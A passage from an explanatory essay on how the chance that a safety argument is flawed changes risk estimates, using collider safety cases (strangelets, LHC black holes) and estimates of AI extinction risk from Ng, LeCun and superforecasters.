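A 1% chance that a scientific argument is flawed is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In 1954, American bomb designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of error overall.

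A flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean more danger, as the collider case shows. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone around to ask the question would be on a planet that had been lucky. When they corrected for this, their upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion a year, about 2,000 times lower than the limit from Dar and colleagues.

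The weak point of the formula is the probability of harm if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this probability is. The answer depends heavily on it, even if the one in a million estimate and the 1% chance of a flaw stay the same.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
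| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The formula can therefore inflate the estimated risk of any feared outcome if the guess for the last input is high enough. Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that, by this reasoning, nobody should drop a pencil, since nobody can be completely certain that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause that outcome, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but it provides no way to choose a number once somebody has thought of a mechanism, however far-fetched.

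They also argue that you should take the formula seriously even if you think there's a 90% chance it's wrong. In their example, the formula raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, and a 10% chance that it's right would still raise the estimate to about one in ten million. But the mugger could make the same argument. If a 10% chance that a method is right is enough to adopt most of its conclusion, the most alarming method will usually determine the estimate.

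A better way to choose the last input is to ask what you would believe if you had never heard the safety argument. Jaffe and colleagues observed that finding a way around the evidence from the Moon and the stars wouldn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely. You would be judging a new physics experiment without that evidence, and many new experiments have been run without harming the planet. So the last input for a collider can reasonably be very small.

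For AI, it is harder to argue that the risk would still be tiny if Ng's calculation were wrong, because well-informed people's estimates range from about 0.1% to 20%. Someone who thinks the calculation has a 10% chance of being badly mistaken, and who would otherwise accept the superforecasters' 0.38%, gets a total of about one in 2,600, which is 3,800 times Ng's figure. Ng could object that he would otherwise look at past technologies, none of which has driven humanity extinct, and get a much lower number. The formula doesn't determine which of these fallback estimates is right.

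Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed also lowers very high estimates. If someone is 99.9% sure that AI will kill everyone, but their argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the risk would be 5% in that case, the total falls to about 90%. The adjustment matters most for people who are nearly certain in either direction, while an estimate of 10% barely changes if you allow for a 1% chance of error.

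Skeptics can shrink the second half of the sum by giving several independent arguments. If two such arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. They argued that any black hole the collider produced would evaporate at once. If it didn't, they said, it would stay electrically charged, and the Earth would already have trapped similar black holes from cosmic rays without harm. If they were wrong about that too, the black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or be a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

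LeCun also gives three arguments, but they aren't all independent. His argument that machines will have no wish to dominate could be right even if the other two are wrong. The other two, that engineers will catch failures early and that nobody will build a dangerous design, both depend on companies being careful, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too.
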